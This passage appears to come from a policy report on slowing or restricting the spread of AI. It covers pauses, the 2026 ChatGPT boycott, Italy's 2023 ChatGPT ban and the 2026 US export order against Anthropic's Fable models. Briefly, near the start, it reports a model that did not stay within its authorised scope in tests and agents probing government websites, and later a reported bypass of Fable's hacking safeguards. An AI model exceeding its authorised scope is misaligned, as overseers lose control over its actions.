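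| OpenAI, September | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests |

The Associated Press linked the September training pause to a different incident, in which agents had probed American government websites over the summer.

In July, employees of AI developers appealed for a slower pace in a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside the companies, coordination across the industry on the speed of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. Altman agreed with the general idea and promised to match that commitment, but neither man promised to stop training.

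The employees' letter and the Hugging Face attack fell in the same month, so timing alone does not show how much each influenced the companies. But the companies halted the kinds of work that had just gone wrong, and OpenAI resumed its largest run once it had strengthened its controls. This looks much more like a response to accidents than to an argument. Persuasion may still have mattered indirectly. Managers who had heard warnings for years about AI escaping control may have taken the break-ins more seriously as a result, though nobody can observe how they would have behaved otherwise.

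Most of these halts restricted one company's training and left its rivals free to continue. A two-week delay is also short compared with the four-month lag between the best closed models and open-weight ones. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, by contrast, kept a finished model from customers, so nobody could buy its outputs, show the public what it could do, or use it to train a copy. That would limit the spread of its capabilities until another developer offered something equally good.

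### Technologies that people did not pursue

The record so far is discouraging, but Katja Grace, who wrote the Asilomar case study, thinks people give up on restraint too easily. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) observed that researchers who feared human extinction had spent a decade and a half trying to make a superhuman machine safe, yet dismissed the idea of delaying it as unrealistic. She suspected they had a bad habit of treating a delay as worthless if it could not last forever, and a regulation as useless if it would miss some dangerous projects.

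Grace's main evidence is a list of valuable technologies that people have slowed for safety or ethical reasons. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacterium killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Hardly anyone tries to clone humans or edit the genes of embryos, even though no worldwide treaty forbids it. Chinese authorities imprisoned a scientist who did edit the genes of babies. She also thinks that economic pressure is weaker than people assume. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to develop a drug from it until 1939.

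The vaccine example also shows how much harm caution can do. Half a million deaths a year is an enormous loss if an earlier vaccine would have worked. Grace argues only that societies do accept such losses, sometimes when they shouldn't.

AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases of this kind under a stricter definition. Someone must have expected to gain substantially from a technology and given it up because of harms that would not fall directly on them. A country that cancels a bomb because it costs too much does not qualify. Fraud, fake images and spam mostly hurt people other than the developer, so anyone who asks a company to withhold a profitable model because of these harms is asking it to resist a temptation of this kind. Extinction risk does not fit the definition, since extinction would kill the developers too.

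*Paths Untaken* (2022), a Verfassungsblog essay by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, argues that people underestimate how common restraint in developing technology is because they rarely see it. The nuclear weapons that exist are well known, but few people know that states considered or began between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them, or that Edward Teller wanted a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. Many abandoned ideas left no public record. Where a record exists, later readers tend to assume that the technology would never have worked, so they don't count the decision to abandon it as restraint.

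The bias is real, but that doesn't tell us how many cases are hidden. Secrecy can also hide failures of restraint. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention against biological weapons and then secretly expanded its programme, so for years it would have looked like a case of successful restraint. Many of Maas's examples also have little to do with caution. English investors ignored mechanical sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them, and French officials let hovertrain development lapse because of conflicts of interest.

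Maas himself doubts that AI will follow the encouraging cases. Restraint has been easier where a technology took many years of work to earn anything, where one institution controlled all the work, or where the public disliked the idea. Generative models earn money at every stage, and many companies build them.

### If a rival carries on

The usual objection to a voluntary pause is that less careful competitors will overtake whoever stops. Grace answers it with a simple game. Two players each decide whether to build a powerful AI, at a cost of 1. If only one builds, it takes everything the other has, worth 10. If both build, neither gains anything from the other. Building also carries a probability p of a disaster that costs each player 10, whoever caused it. With p at 50 per cent, the first player can expect these results:

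| | Rival builds | Rival refrains |
|---|---|---|
| Build | −6 | −1 |
| Refrain | −10 | 0 |

Each player's best choice is to do whatever the rival does. Both would be better off if neither built, and in that position neither has a reason to start building. So a dangerous technology does not automatically produce a race.

The game can be worked through for any p. If the rival refrains, building yields

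10(1 − p) − 10p − 1 = 9 − 20p

which is worse than nothing once p exceeds 45 per cent. If the rival builds, building yields −1 − 10p and refraining yields −10, so building is better until p reaches 90 per cent. Grace stresses that she made up the payoffs, and a disaster that ended humanity should surely cost more than 10. Raising its cost to 100 lowers the first threshold from 45 to about 8 per cent. The second stays at 90, because in this game the disaster is equally likely whether one player builds or both do.

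Competition is therefore a strong objection when a developer expects its rivals to continue, but a much weaker one when it can trust them to stop. Because convincing one company of the danger is not enough, the 2023 signatories wanted a verifiable pause that included every major developer, and supporters of a pause often end up asking for enforceable limits. When the worst a model can do is a lesser harm, such as helping people write spam, p is close to zero, and each player gains by building whatever the other does.

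Caution does better in Grace's more detailed models. In one of them, a player who invests fully in safety has no chance of finishing first, but half of that safety work also protects the rival's system. Even if the rival invests nothing in safety and an unsafe AI has only a 7 per cent chance of destroying everything, the player does best by putting all its effort into safety. This result depends on the rival using the research. Grace claims only that the case for racing is much less obvious than it sounds, not that the models are accurate.

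A single defector does more damage to an effort to prevent diffusion than to a pause at the frontier. If four of five leading companies stop training, fewer teams are pushing ahead and the next advance may come later. But keeping weights private fails if even one of the five publishes an equally good model, because anyone can then download it. Two students at Brown University were enough to end several organisations' restraint over GPT-2. An appeal to keep a capability scarce has to persuade everybody who can reproduce it, and that group grows each year as training gets cheaper.

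Another objection is that progress may jump when a pause ends. Suppose, as earlier, that spending on hardware grows 2.5-fold a year, chips improve 1.4-fold and algorithms improve 3-fold. Together they increase what the largest training run can achieve, measured in compute, about tenfold a year, or about threefold in six months. If developers stop only their largest runs for six months and everything else continues, the first run after the pause will be about as strong as if nobody had paused. Society would then face one threefold step instead of several smaller ones, and would have less chance to learn along the way.

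The calculation is probably too pessimistic, because it assumes that a pause would slow neither investment nor research. Investors may spend less on chips if developers are not allowed to use them for large training runs, and some discoveries come only from working with the largest models. The calculation also leaves out what people do during the pause. The biologists at Asilomar realised that they could engineer bacteria that would hardly survive outside a laboratory, and the NIH then required such bacteria for some of the riskier work. If AI developers used six months to find an equally good safeguard, the pause could be worthwhile even if it did not delay later models.

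## The 2026 boycott of ChatGPT

In late January 2026, American activists began asking people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions and delete the app, in a campaign they called QuitGPT. Unlike people who only appeal to AI developers to stop, paying customers can withhold their money if the developers refuse.

The organisers did not want to make AI scarce, and said in an interview, *Raving Against the Machine*, that they were "not an anti-AI movement". But a boycott is one of the few measures open to people with no power over chips, laws or model weights, so it matters whether a boycott could slow the spread of models.

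### From a donation to a Pentagon contract

The QuitGPT campaign began after public records revealed that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had each given $12.5 million to MAGA Inc., a political fund that supports President Trump, according to TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott*. On its website, QuitGPT also said that the immigration agency ICE screened résumés with a tool built on GPT-4, that OpenAI was paying for attacks on politicians who wanted to regulate AI, and that ChatGPT made some users dependent or deepened their delusions. The organisers promised to end the boycott once OpenAI's executives stopped donating to Trump, the Republicans and the industry's political funds.

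Far more people joined the boycott at the end of February over a new grievance, OpenAI's contract with the Defense Department. Anthropic had asked the department to guarantee that it would not use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that kill without human oversight. The Trump administration refused and labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", as KTVU's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* (2026) reports. OpenAI announced its own contract within hours, on 27 February. QuitGPT's organisers then demanded that OpenAI refuse those two uses as well.

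### How many people quit

The organisers' own totals for the campaign grew quickly, partly because they changed what they were counting. They first claimed that more than 17,000 people had cancelled or promised to. They then claimed 700,000 pledges, a figure that Dagens could not verify in *'GoodbyeGPT' campaign claims 700,000 users are abandoning ChatGPT*. By mid-February QuitGPT was counting everyone who had "taken action", including people who had only shared the campaign on social media. The campaign's total of 2.5 million, which KTVU reported in early March, therefore mixes cancellations, pledges and shares. In *Raving Against the Machine*, the organisers claimed 4.5 million, counting everyone who had joined through social media or a petition.

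Even if they are right, the money involved is small. In *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?*, Alberto (2026) puts OpenAI's annualised revenue in late 2025 at over $20 billion. He also reports about 50 million paying subscribers among 900 million weekly users, though his own calculation assumes that one user in 20 pays. The losses below are calculated at $20 a month per paying subscriber for a year.

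| Claimed participants | Loss if all had paid | Share of $20 billion | Loss if one in 20 had paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17,000 | $4 million | 0.02% | $0.2 million |
| 700,000 | $168 million | 0.84% | $8.4 million |
| 2.5 million | $600 million | 3% | $30 million |
| 4.5 million | $1.08 billion | 5.4% | $54 million |

For the later totals, the last column is probably closer to the truth, since sharing a post takes almost no effort and most ChatGPT users never paid. The organisers estimated that they had caused over 200,000 cancellations. That is roughly one in 20 of the 4.5 million people they claimed, so they may have made a similar assumption instead of counting. That many cancellations would cost OpenAI about $48 million a year. The organisers also said the cancellations had cut OpenAI's market value by $1.5 billion. But OpenAI's shares were not publicly traded, so they had no market price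 to fall, and the figure is presumably the lost revenue multiplied by about 31.

Independent data confirm that many people were angry, but do not show how many left. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) cites estimates from the analytics company Sensor Tower that US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose by 295 per cent from the previous day on 28 February, the day after the Pentagon announcement. The organisers claimed a rise of almost 600 per cent. Sensor Tower published only percentages, and someone who deletes the app may still have a subscription. The number of Americans using ChatGPT fell by 13 per cent that Saturday and by another 5 per cent on Sunday, but it was only 2 per cent lower than in the previous week, so much of the drop was probably the usual weekend decline.

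Receipts are better evidence about subscribers. YipitData's *ChatGPT Subscribers Paying for Claude Had Lower Retention* followed about 41,000 Americans who were paying for ChatGPT but not Claude at the end of 2025. Six months later, after the height of the boycott, 80.4 per cent were still paying for ChatGPT, so about one in five had left for any reason. If the same share of the 35 million individual subscribers in Alberto's figures had left, the total would be nearly 7 million, and the 200,000 cancellations the organisers claimed would be about 3 per cent of it. The comparison is rough because the receipts come only from the United States and miss some cancellations.

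ChatGPT's total audience did not visibly shrink either. It had more than 900 million weekly users when the boycott peaked, and in June TechSpot's *ChatGPT becomes the fastest app to reach 1 billion monthly active users* (2026) reported a billion monthly users of the app, 62 per cent more than a year before. A monthly count includes people who open the app only once or twice, so these two figures do not prove that ChatGPT grew after February. But the annual growth is hard to reconcile with a large exodus.

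### Where the customers went

QuitGPT made leaving easy by recommending other chatbots. Its first suggestion was Confer, which uses an open model, but it said even Claude or Google's Gemini was better than ChatGPT. Claude ranked 124th on Apple's American App Store on 28 January. A month later it was first, and by Monday 2 March it led on all phone systems in the country, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). That day, more Americans downloaded Claude than ChatGPT for the first time.

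ChatGPT's mobile audience was still 60 times as large as Claude's. If 1 per cent of ChatGPT's users had switched to Claude, Claude's audience would have grown by 60 per cent. A migration could therefore transform Anthropic's consumer business while barely affecting OpenAI's.

Some of the newcomers to Claude seem to have stayed. Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos surveyed American adults three times that spring. The share who had used Claude in the past week was 3.0 per cent in the first days of March, 4.4 per cent in the middle of the month and 4.3 per cent in early April. Each figure rests on fewer than a hundred Claude users, and the rise is barely statistically significant. Card payments by 28 million consumers show that about 75 per cent more people were paying for Claude by mid-May than in January, and that growth continued after a spike in March, according to The Next Web's *Claude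 is winning over paying consumers in a market ChatGPT has owned* (2026).

The boycott only partly explains this. Alberto points out that ChatGPT's share of the American market for chatbot apps had already fallen from 69.1 per cent in January 2025 to 45.3 per cent in January 2026, while Gemini and Elon Musk's Grok gained share. People were already discovering alternatives before they had a political reason to look for them.

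Substitution on this scale leaves the total use of generative models almost unchanged. If all 2.5 million people in the March total had used ChatGPT and quit, it would have lost 0.28 per cent of its weekly users. If nine in ten of them had then taken up another chatbot (an invented rate), only 250,000 people, less than 0.03 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users, would have given up chatbots altogether. The subscription fees of those who switched would still have funded new models, but at another company.

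Users who left ChatGPT could still end up with a chatbot from a company that had military customers. By June, TechSpot was citing reports that the National Security Agency was using an Anthropic model for offensive hacking. Google had signed its own deal with the Pentagon.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI made some concessions. *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026) reported on 3 March that the company wanted to add explicit bans on domestic surveillance to the contract. Altman had admitted the night before that he shouldn't have rushed the deal and that it had looked "opportunistic and sloppy". According to FOX 13 Seattle's *OpenAI revising Pentagon contract; CEO Altman admits 'sloppy' deal*, the new terms meant the Pentagon could not intentionally use OpenAI's technology to monitor Americans, even with data it had bought commercially. Intelligence agencies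 would need further approval to use the technology at all.

The boycott was only one source of pressure. The organisers said OpenAI's staff were unhappy too. Anthropic had also just refused a contract without such limits. TechSpot thought the revised terms still had several obvious loopholes. The organisers were still urging people to delete ChatGPT in June, according to Tom's Guide's *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT*. They evidently did not believe OpenAI had met their demands, which included an end to the donations.

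It is not unusual for a company to concede quickly to a boycott even when it has lost little revenue. The sociologist Brayden King, who studied boycotts of American companies between 1990 and 2005, found that press coverage influenced companies to give in more than lost sales did. Companies whose reputations were already declining were also more likely to give in. But only about a quarter of the boycotts that attracted national coverage won a concession.

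The historian Rutger Bregman, who promoted QuitGPT, argues in the Irish Examiner's *Quit ChatGPT now, your subscription is bankrolling authoritarianism* that boycotts succeed when they are narrow and easy. He cites the campaigns against Nestlé from 1977 and the American beer Bud Light in 2023, but these examples are less encouraging than he suggests. Nestlé held out for about seven years before it agreed to follow international rules on marketing baby formula. Bud Light lost roughly a quarter of its sales after conservatives objected to a promotion with a transgender influencer, and the Mexican lager Modelo overtook it as the country's best-selling beer. Neither boycott stopped people from buying formula or beer.

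These examples show why it is difficult to restrict AI through a boycott. People can join easily when they have a good alternative to switch to, but switching does not reduce the overall demand for AI.

### Giving up generative AI altogether

A boycott meant to reduce demand would have to cover every supplier. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, called for such a boycott in September 2026. In *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI* (Marcus, 2026), he argues that developers admit their work is dangerous but have no serious plan to make it safe, and that the government is too close to them to act. He thinks human extinction is unlikely but fears AI-designed pathogens, wars and attacks on infrastructure. He would lift the boycott once models could be trusted to follow instructions.

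Marcus expects critics to ask what would stop China from continuing, and replies that the United States should make a deal with it. That reply considerably weakens the case for a boycott, because consumers can't negotiate treaties. A boycott might at best push politicians towards one, and if governments did agree to stop building such models, the boycott would be largely unnecessary.

A boycott of all AI would also be broader and harder than a boycott of ChatGPT. KESQ's *Is it actually possible to boycott AI in 2026?* (2026) notes that AI already runs inside search engines, email, banking, maps and phones. Someone can delete ChatGPT in ten seconds but may need months to find a bank that uses no AI, if one exists.

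Businesses would have to join as well. Two corporate customers supplied about a fifth of Anthropic's revenue, according to The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026), an analysis of Anthropic's October filings before it sold shares to the public. Cancelling personal subscriptions would not directly reduce that revenue. But Anthropic told investors that individual Claude users often persuade their employers to buy it. Losing individual customers might therefore eventually cost a developer more than their subscriptions.

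Campaigners can also approach institutions. One QuitGPT supporter collected 500 signatures asking the University of Edinburgh to cancel a contract that the organisers valued at over a million dollars a year. A million dollars a year equals about 4,200 individual subscriptions at $20 a month.

Developers could survive a drop in sales for some time because investors already cover huge losses. Anthropic lost $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026. Investors accept such losses because they expect many more customers later, so boycotters would have to convince them that those customers won't come. Even then, open-weight models would remain available, and people who run a model they have already downloaded pay its developer nothing, so they have no subscription to cancel.

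No one knows how many people would have to refuse. Alberto cites an experiment in which Damon Centola and colleagues had groups of 20 people settle on a convention, then planted members who pushed for a different one. The groups switched once the dissenters made up about a quarter of the group. A quarter of ChatGPT's weekly users would be 225 million people, though Alberto admits that the experiment was about social norms and not products. The comparison fits a general boycott better than QuitGPT, since supporters of a general boycott would be trying to make using AI unacceptable, not to move people to another app.

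### When the buyer needs the people who refuse

A refusal is harder for a buyer to ignore when it comes from people whose work the buyer needs. On 2 May 2023, about 11,500 film and television writers in the Writers Guild of America went on strike, mainly over pay but also for limits on AI. The studios had rejected the proposed limits and offered annual meetings about technology instead. Productions shut down, the actors' union began its own strike in July, and the writers returned to work on 27 September with a new contract.

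The contract allowed the use of AI, but text from a model could not count as a writer's work or as source material. A studio therefore could not have a model write a draft and then give a smaller credit to the person who revised it. Studios had to tell writers if any material they gave them was AI-generated, and could not force anyone to use AI. Writers could choose to use it if the studio agreed.

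Unlike OpenAI's customers, the writers were hard to replace. The guild represented most experienced screenwriters and forbade its members to work for the studios during the strike. The writers went nearly five months without pay, and camera crews, caterers and drivers lost work too.

The writers won much more precise terms than QuitGPT did, but those terms applied only to the studios that signed the contract, not to AI developers. The contract even left open whether studios could train models on the writers' scripts, and the guild only reserved the right to object.

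To prevent a model from being built, the engineers who build it would have to refuse to work on it. They are scarce and expensive to replace, but they would have to refuse at every company able to do the work. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage, several resigned, and Google let the contract lapse. Palantir, another American technology company, later took over the work.

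## Government bans on hosted models: Italy in 2023 and the United States in 2026

A government can block a model that runs on a company's servers by sending that company a single order, whereas a boycott or strike needs thousands of people before a company gives way. Italy did this to ChatGPT in 2023, and the United States did it to two of Anthropic's models in 2026. Each time, the service became unavailable within about a day and came back within a month.

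### Italy's order against ChatGPT

On 31 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, announced that it had ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. The Garante enforces the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, which requires companies to have a legal basis for any use of personal data. The Garante saw no such basis for the mass of personal data OpenAI had collected to train its models. It also objected that OpenAI didn't tell people how it used their data, that ChatGPT gave false information about real people, and that nothing kept young children from signing up. OpenAI had 20 days to respond and risked a fine of up to €20 million or 4 per cent of its worldwide turnover.

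OpenAI could not run ChatGPT in Italy without processing Italians' data, so it blocked Italian internet addresses. In mid-April the Garante listed the changes the company would have to make. OpenAI then published an explanation of how it used personal data in training. It gave everyone in Europe, including people who had never used ChatGPT, a form for objecting to that use. Italian users had to confirm that they were adults, or at least 13 with a parent's consent. ChatGPT returned on 28 April, four weeks after the block began, and OpenAI kept the models it had trained on the disputed data.

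### What the block did to programmers

The ban cut off access overnight in Italy but not in neighbouring countries, which made it a natural experiment. Economists measured how the work of Italian programmers changed after the ban and subtracted the change in similar countries over the same days. The subtraction removes the effect of anything that affected all the countries equally, such as the approach of Easter.

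Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, studied the output of over 8,000 users in Italy, Austria and France of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They reported that Italian output fell by around 50 per cent in the first two business days after the ban and then recovered. The fall was in the chance that a user would publish a release, a finished version of a program for others to install. Among programmers who listed an employer or other organisation, only about 2.4 per cent published a release on a given day, and the ban lowered that by 1.2 percentage points.

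Three broader measures of activity showed no significant change for these programmers, and none of the four measures changed significantly for those without an organisation. If the eight comparisons were independent, the probability that chance alone would make at least one significant at the 5 per cent level would be about 34 per cent (1 − 0.95^8). The measures overlap, so the real risk of a false positive is smaller. Even so, the data don't show that Italian programmers did half as much work.

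Kreitmeir and Raschky also compared Italy with a weighted mix of other EU countries that had behaved similarly before the ban. They found that Italians began using more tools to get round the ban, such as virtual private networks (VPNs), which make a computer appear to be in another country. Time spent setting these up might explain some of the drop in releases.

A year later the same economists replaced their paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024). They now studied over 36,000 users, added Spain to the comparison, and looked at four working days on either side of the ban. Less experienced programmers were about 10 per cent more likely to record some output in the first two business days without ChatGPT, and the quality of their work rose too, measured partly by the share of their proposed changes that project owners accepted. Experienced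 programmers produced about as much as before, but did slightly less routine work, such as fixing bugs.

The two papers differ mainly because they measure different things in different groups. The first paper measures releases, which are rare and come at the end of a stretch of work, while the second paper's measures include ordinary code contributions. The first mainly compares people with and without an organisation, and the second compares experienced and inexperienced programmers. They roughly agree on one point: the early drop in releases was clear only among people who had opened their accounts before 2016, who were probably more experienced. The authors have withdrawn the first paper in favour of the second, so 50 per cent is no longer a sound estimate of the ban's effect.

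Beginners may have done better without ChatGPT because it was often wrong about code in early 2023, and they are less likely than experienced programmers to notice errors. Kreitmeir and Raschky cite a test in which 52 per cent of its answers to 517 programming questions were incorrect, and participants overlooked the errors 39 per cent of the time.

Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Beyond Code*: beginners gained the most productivity from having access to ChatGPT. They followed 88,022 developers of open-source software in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before the four-week ban until four weeks after it. Losing ChatGPT reduced productivity (measured by new projects, saved code and proposed changes) by 6.4 per cent and the use of new programming languages by 8.4 per cent. When ChatGPT returned, developers reviewed and discussed each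 other's work 9.6 per cent more.

Bonabi and colleagues think that a few days is too short a time to see these effects, because programmers design, write and test software over weeks. This is plausible, since a beginner could benefit at first from no longer following the model's wrong answers, but later suffer from not having its help. But in a longer study, unrelated events in Italy would be more likely to affect the results.

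A fall as large as 6.4 per cent is a little surprising, because the average includes developers who never used ChatGPT and those who reached it through a VPN. In a field experiment that Bonabi and colleagues cite, programmers with GitHub Copilot, a tool that completes code, finished about 26 per cent more tasks. Losing a tool that useful would cut a programmer's output by about 21 per cent (0.26 / 1.26). For the average to fall by 6.4 per cent, about 31 per cent of all the developers would have had to lose such a tool, which is a high share only four months after ChatGPT's launch, but not an impossible one.

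Italy's 2023 ban on ChatGPT did very little to keep Italians from using generative AI. Kreitmeir and Raschky note that Copilot, which ran on OpenAI's technology, kept working throughout. They also list Anthropic's Claude and Google's Bard as alternatives, though at the time Bard was open only in the United States and Britain. The Garante wanted to change how OpenAI treated personal data, not to make generative AI scarce, and after four weeks it had obtained changes that applied across Europe.

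### Eighteen days without Fable

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It gave Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, only to a small group of partners working on cyber defence. Three days later, the company received a letter from the US Commerce Department barring foreign nationals from accessing either model without a licence. The restriction applied both abroad and in the United States, and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. A law firm's guide in The National Law Review, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), describes this as the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

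Within hours of the department's order, Anthropic shut off both models for everyone, although the order did not require it to cut off Americans. The order took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). An internet address gives only a rough location, so blocking foreign addresses would have missed a French student in Boston. Anthropic's older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

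The government acted because someone had reported a way to bypass the safeguards meant to stop people from using Fable for hacking. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, called the problem grave and said that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the method was narrow, that the letter gave no details of the government's concern, and that other public models could do the same things. It later reported that at least eight of them, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could reproduce the most serious result.

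Both sides had interests at stake. Anthropic had a new product to sell and was preparing to go public. The administration had been fighting the company since the Pentagon dispute, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, publicly celebrated the order. But Anthropic's claim about other models is specific enough for outsiders to check, and Anthropic says government testers agreed that its safeguards were extremely strong. If the company is right, the department withdrew a model over something people could still do with competing models.

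### Is using a model an export?

The Commerce Department has wide powers over exports, but it isn't clear that Anthropic had exported anything. The department used an "is informed" letter, which lets it require a single company to get a licence from then on, without consulting the public. Officials had used such letters before to block sales of chips to China. The export rules also cover technology that never leaves the country. If a company releases controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States, the law treats the release as an export to that person's home country, known as a "deemed export".

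Rozenshtein, a law professor, considers three things that the department might claim to control. The model's weights are the clearest case, because they are the technology itself. But customers never receive them, so controlling them would affect only Anthropic's foreign staff, perhaps including people it needed to repair the safeguards. The rules also cover information necessary to develop or use controlled items, such as tools for cyberattacks, which might justify blocking some of the model's answers. Control over all access is the hardest to defend, because it includes harmless uses such as a foreigner asking for a cake recipe, and this is what the order covered.

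*Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, explains why using a hosted model may not count as an export. Fable's users receive its replies, but not its weights, design or source code. In 2016 the Commerce Department's export bureau, BIS, wrote that potential access to a technology doesn't count as releasing it, and it had also left cloud computing outside the rules. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that existing law didn't cover it.

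The government's best answer is probably that customers can use a model's replies to train a copy, a process called distillation. Harvard Law Review compares this to reconstructing source code from object code, the form of a program that a computer executes. A patient engineer can do that, yet the deemed-export rule excludes object code. The comparison is reasonable but not decisive, because distillation may be much easier. Anthropic would also find it awkward to call the risk theoretical, because it has complained that Chinese developers copy its models' abilities this way.

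Even if access can be an export, the letter had other weaknesses. The department cited a rule about military intelligence in particular countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, but applied it to every foreigner. It also didn't explain what military use it was concerned about. The export rules contain an exception for software already widely available. Sanctions law covers some cloud services, but it has an exception for "informational materials", and the text a chatbot produces might well qualify.

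A company called Legion Legaltech sued the government on 23 June. A week later the department lifted the order.

### What Anthropic gave in return

The restrictions ended in two steps. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to over 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). On 30 June Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that Mythos 5 and Fable 5 no longer needed export licences. This included deemed exports, so Anthropic's foreign staff could work on the models again (Cyber Security News, 2026, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July.

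Lutnick lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to look for security risks and deal with them proactively, DW reported, citing a letter seen by Reuters. Anthropic said it would give officials earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, assign staff to work with government testers, quickly report serious ways to bypass the safeguards, and set aside computing power for government research.

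Anthropic began drafting a common scale for rating such problems with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. A method would score higher if it let people do much more than they could with existing tools, worked for many kinds of attack, took little effort to use and was easy to find. If Anthropic's tests are right, the method behind the June order would score low on the first criterion.

Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocks the reported method in over 99 per cent of cases. The filter makes Fable refuse harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, and Opus 4.8 answers them instead. The product that users got back was therefore slightly more restricted than before.

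Some of this would probably have happened anyway. Anthropic had been working with government testers for almost two years, and had spent the previous weeks helping officials prepare the executive order on AI that President Trump signed on 2 June. The ban may have made the company promise more, and sooner, but it isn't possible to tell how much more.

The Garante's procedure had one clear advantage over Commerce's. The Garante published its objections, a list of remedies and a deadline, so OpenAI knew what it had to do, while Anthropic had to work out from conversations what had gone wrong. Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a fair and transparent process that Congress had written into law. Rozenshtein also thinks Congress should set standards if officials are going to switch models on and off.

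### Approval customer by customer

The government soon influenced another release without issuing an order. On 24 June, while Fable was still unavailable, Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that officials had asked the company to limit access to its next model, GPT-5.6. The Decoder reports that the government would approve customers one at a time during a preview. The preview began two days later with around 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI linked the arrangement to the executive order of 2 June, which directed agencies to design a way to vet new models. Fortune (2026) explained that the agencies hadn't finished it, so OpenAI released the model in stages at the government's request.

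On 8 July, *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout* (Stan, 2026) reported that the Commerce Department had cleared the model for wide release. OpenAI opened it to the public the next day, ending a 13-day preview. A White House official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the government had given no clearance, because companies don't need it and they alone decide when to release their models. The executive order does rule out mandatory licences.

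The official was formally right. However, OpenAI received the request less than two weeks after the same department had forced its main rival to withdraw its best product, and a company in that position may not feel free to refuse. But fear of an order can't be the whole explanation. *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (Axios, 2026) cites a source who said that OpenAI had been discussing the release with officials since before the action against Anthropic. Altman told his staff that he didn't want customer approval to become the normal arrangement.

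OpenAI used the time to have people try to break the model's safeguards for two more weeks. This testing was worth a 13-day delay, but the delay was far too short to affect how widely the model's abilities would spread over the following year.

### What people could use instead

During the Italian ban, anyone in Italy with a VPN could keep using ChatGPT by appearing to be in another country. This didn't work with Fable, because Anthropic had switched it off everywhere. People who wanted a chatbot or help with programming still had Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and many others, so for most purposes the difference can't have been large. The partners Anthropic had chosen to receive Mythos lost more. They used it to find weaknesses in their own software, and by Anthropic's account no other model was as good at this. The order cut off their access for two weeks.

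The order also gave foreign customers a reason to prefer open-weight models. If an American company loses permission to serve these customers overnight, they can keep using a model stored on their own computers, because officials cannot switch it off. Rozenshtein thought a long ban might shake confidence in the American AI industry as a whole.

Some customers may have switched for this reason, but the move to open models had begun long before. Graylin and Rosenwasser's OpenRouter figures imply that Chinese open-weight models had been gaining about three percentage points of usage a month since late 2024, or nearly two points every 18 days, though the figures don't measure quite the same thing at the start and end of the period. Only a larger jump in late June would suggest that the Fable ban had driven customers away. Even then, a new model or a price cut in the same weeks could have caused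 it. If the ban was the cause, some customers should also have returned in July.

A government that blocks a foreign chatbot for much longer may mainly help its own developers. People in China have never had normal access to ChatGPT, because the authorities block it and OpenAI doesn't offer it there. They use Chinese chatbots instead, and some of the developers of those chatbots now publish models that people download worldwide.

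Switching off a hosted model keeps a capability scarce only if the model is better than anything else people can get. The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months, so an order against a new frontier model might keep its capabilities scarce for about that long, or for less time if a rival company sells an equally good model. By the time Italy blocked ChatGPT, LLaMA's weights had been circulating for about a month, and Alpaca had shown that they could power a passable chatbot.

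## Release to selected users: Claude Mythos and GPT-6 Astra

The Italian and American orders took effect within about a day because ChatGPT and Fable ran on their developers' servers. A developer can also restrict a hosted model voluntarily, by choosing its customers and limiting what they can do with it. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at breaking into software, and OpenAI did the same in September with GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic expected other developers to catch up and wanted to give defenders a head start of a few months.

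### What a provider can control

A company that runs a model for its customers can restrict it in several ways, known as deployment controls. Each control limits some of the routes by which a capability spreads.

| Control | Route it narrows | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
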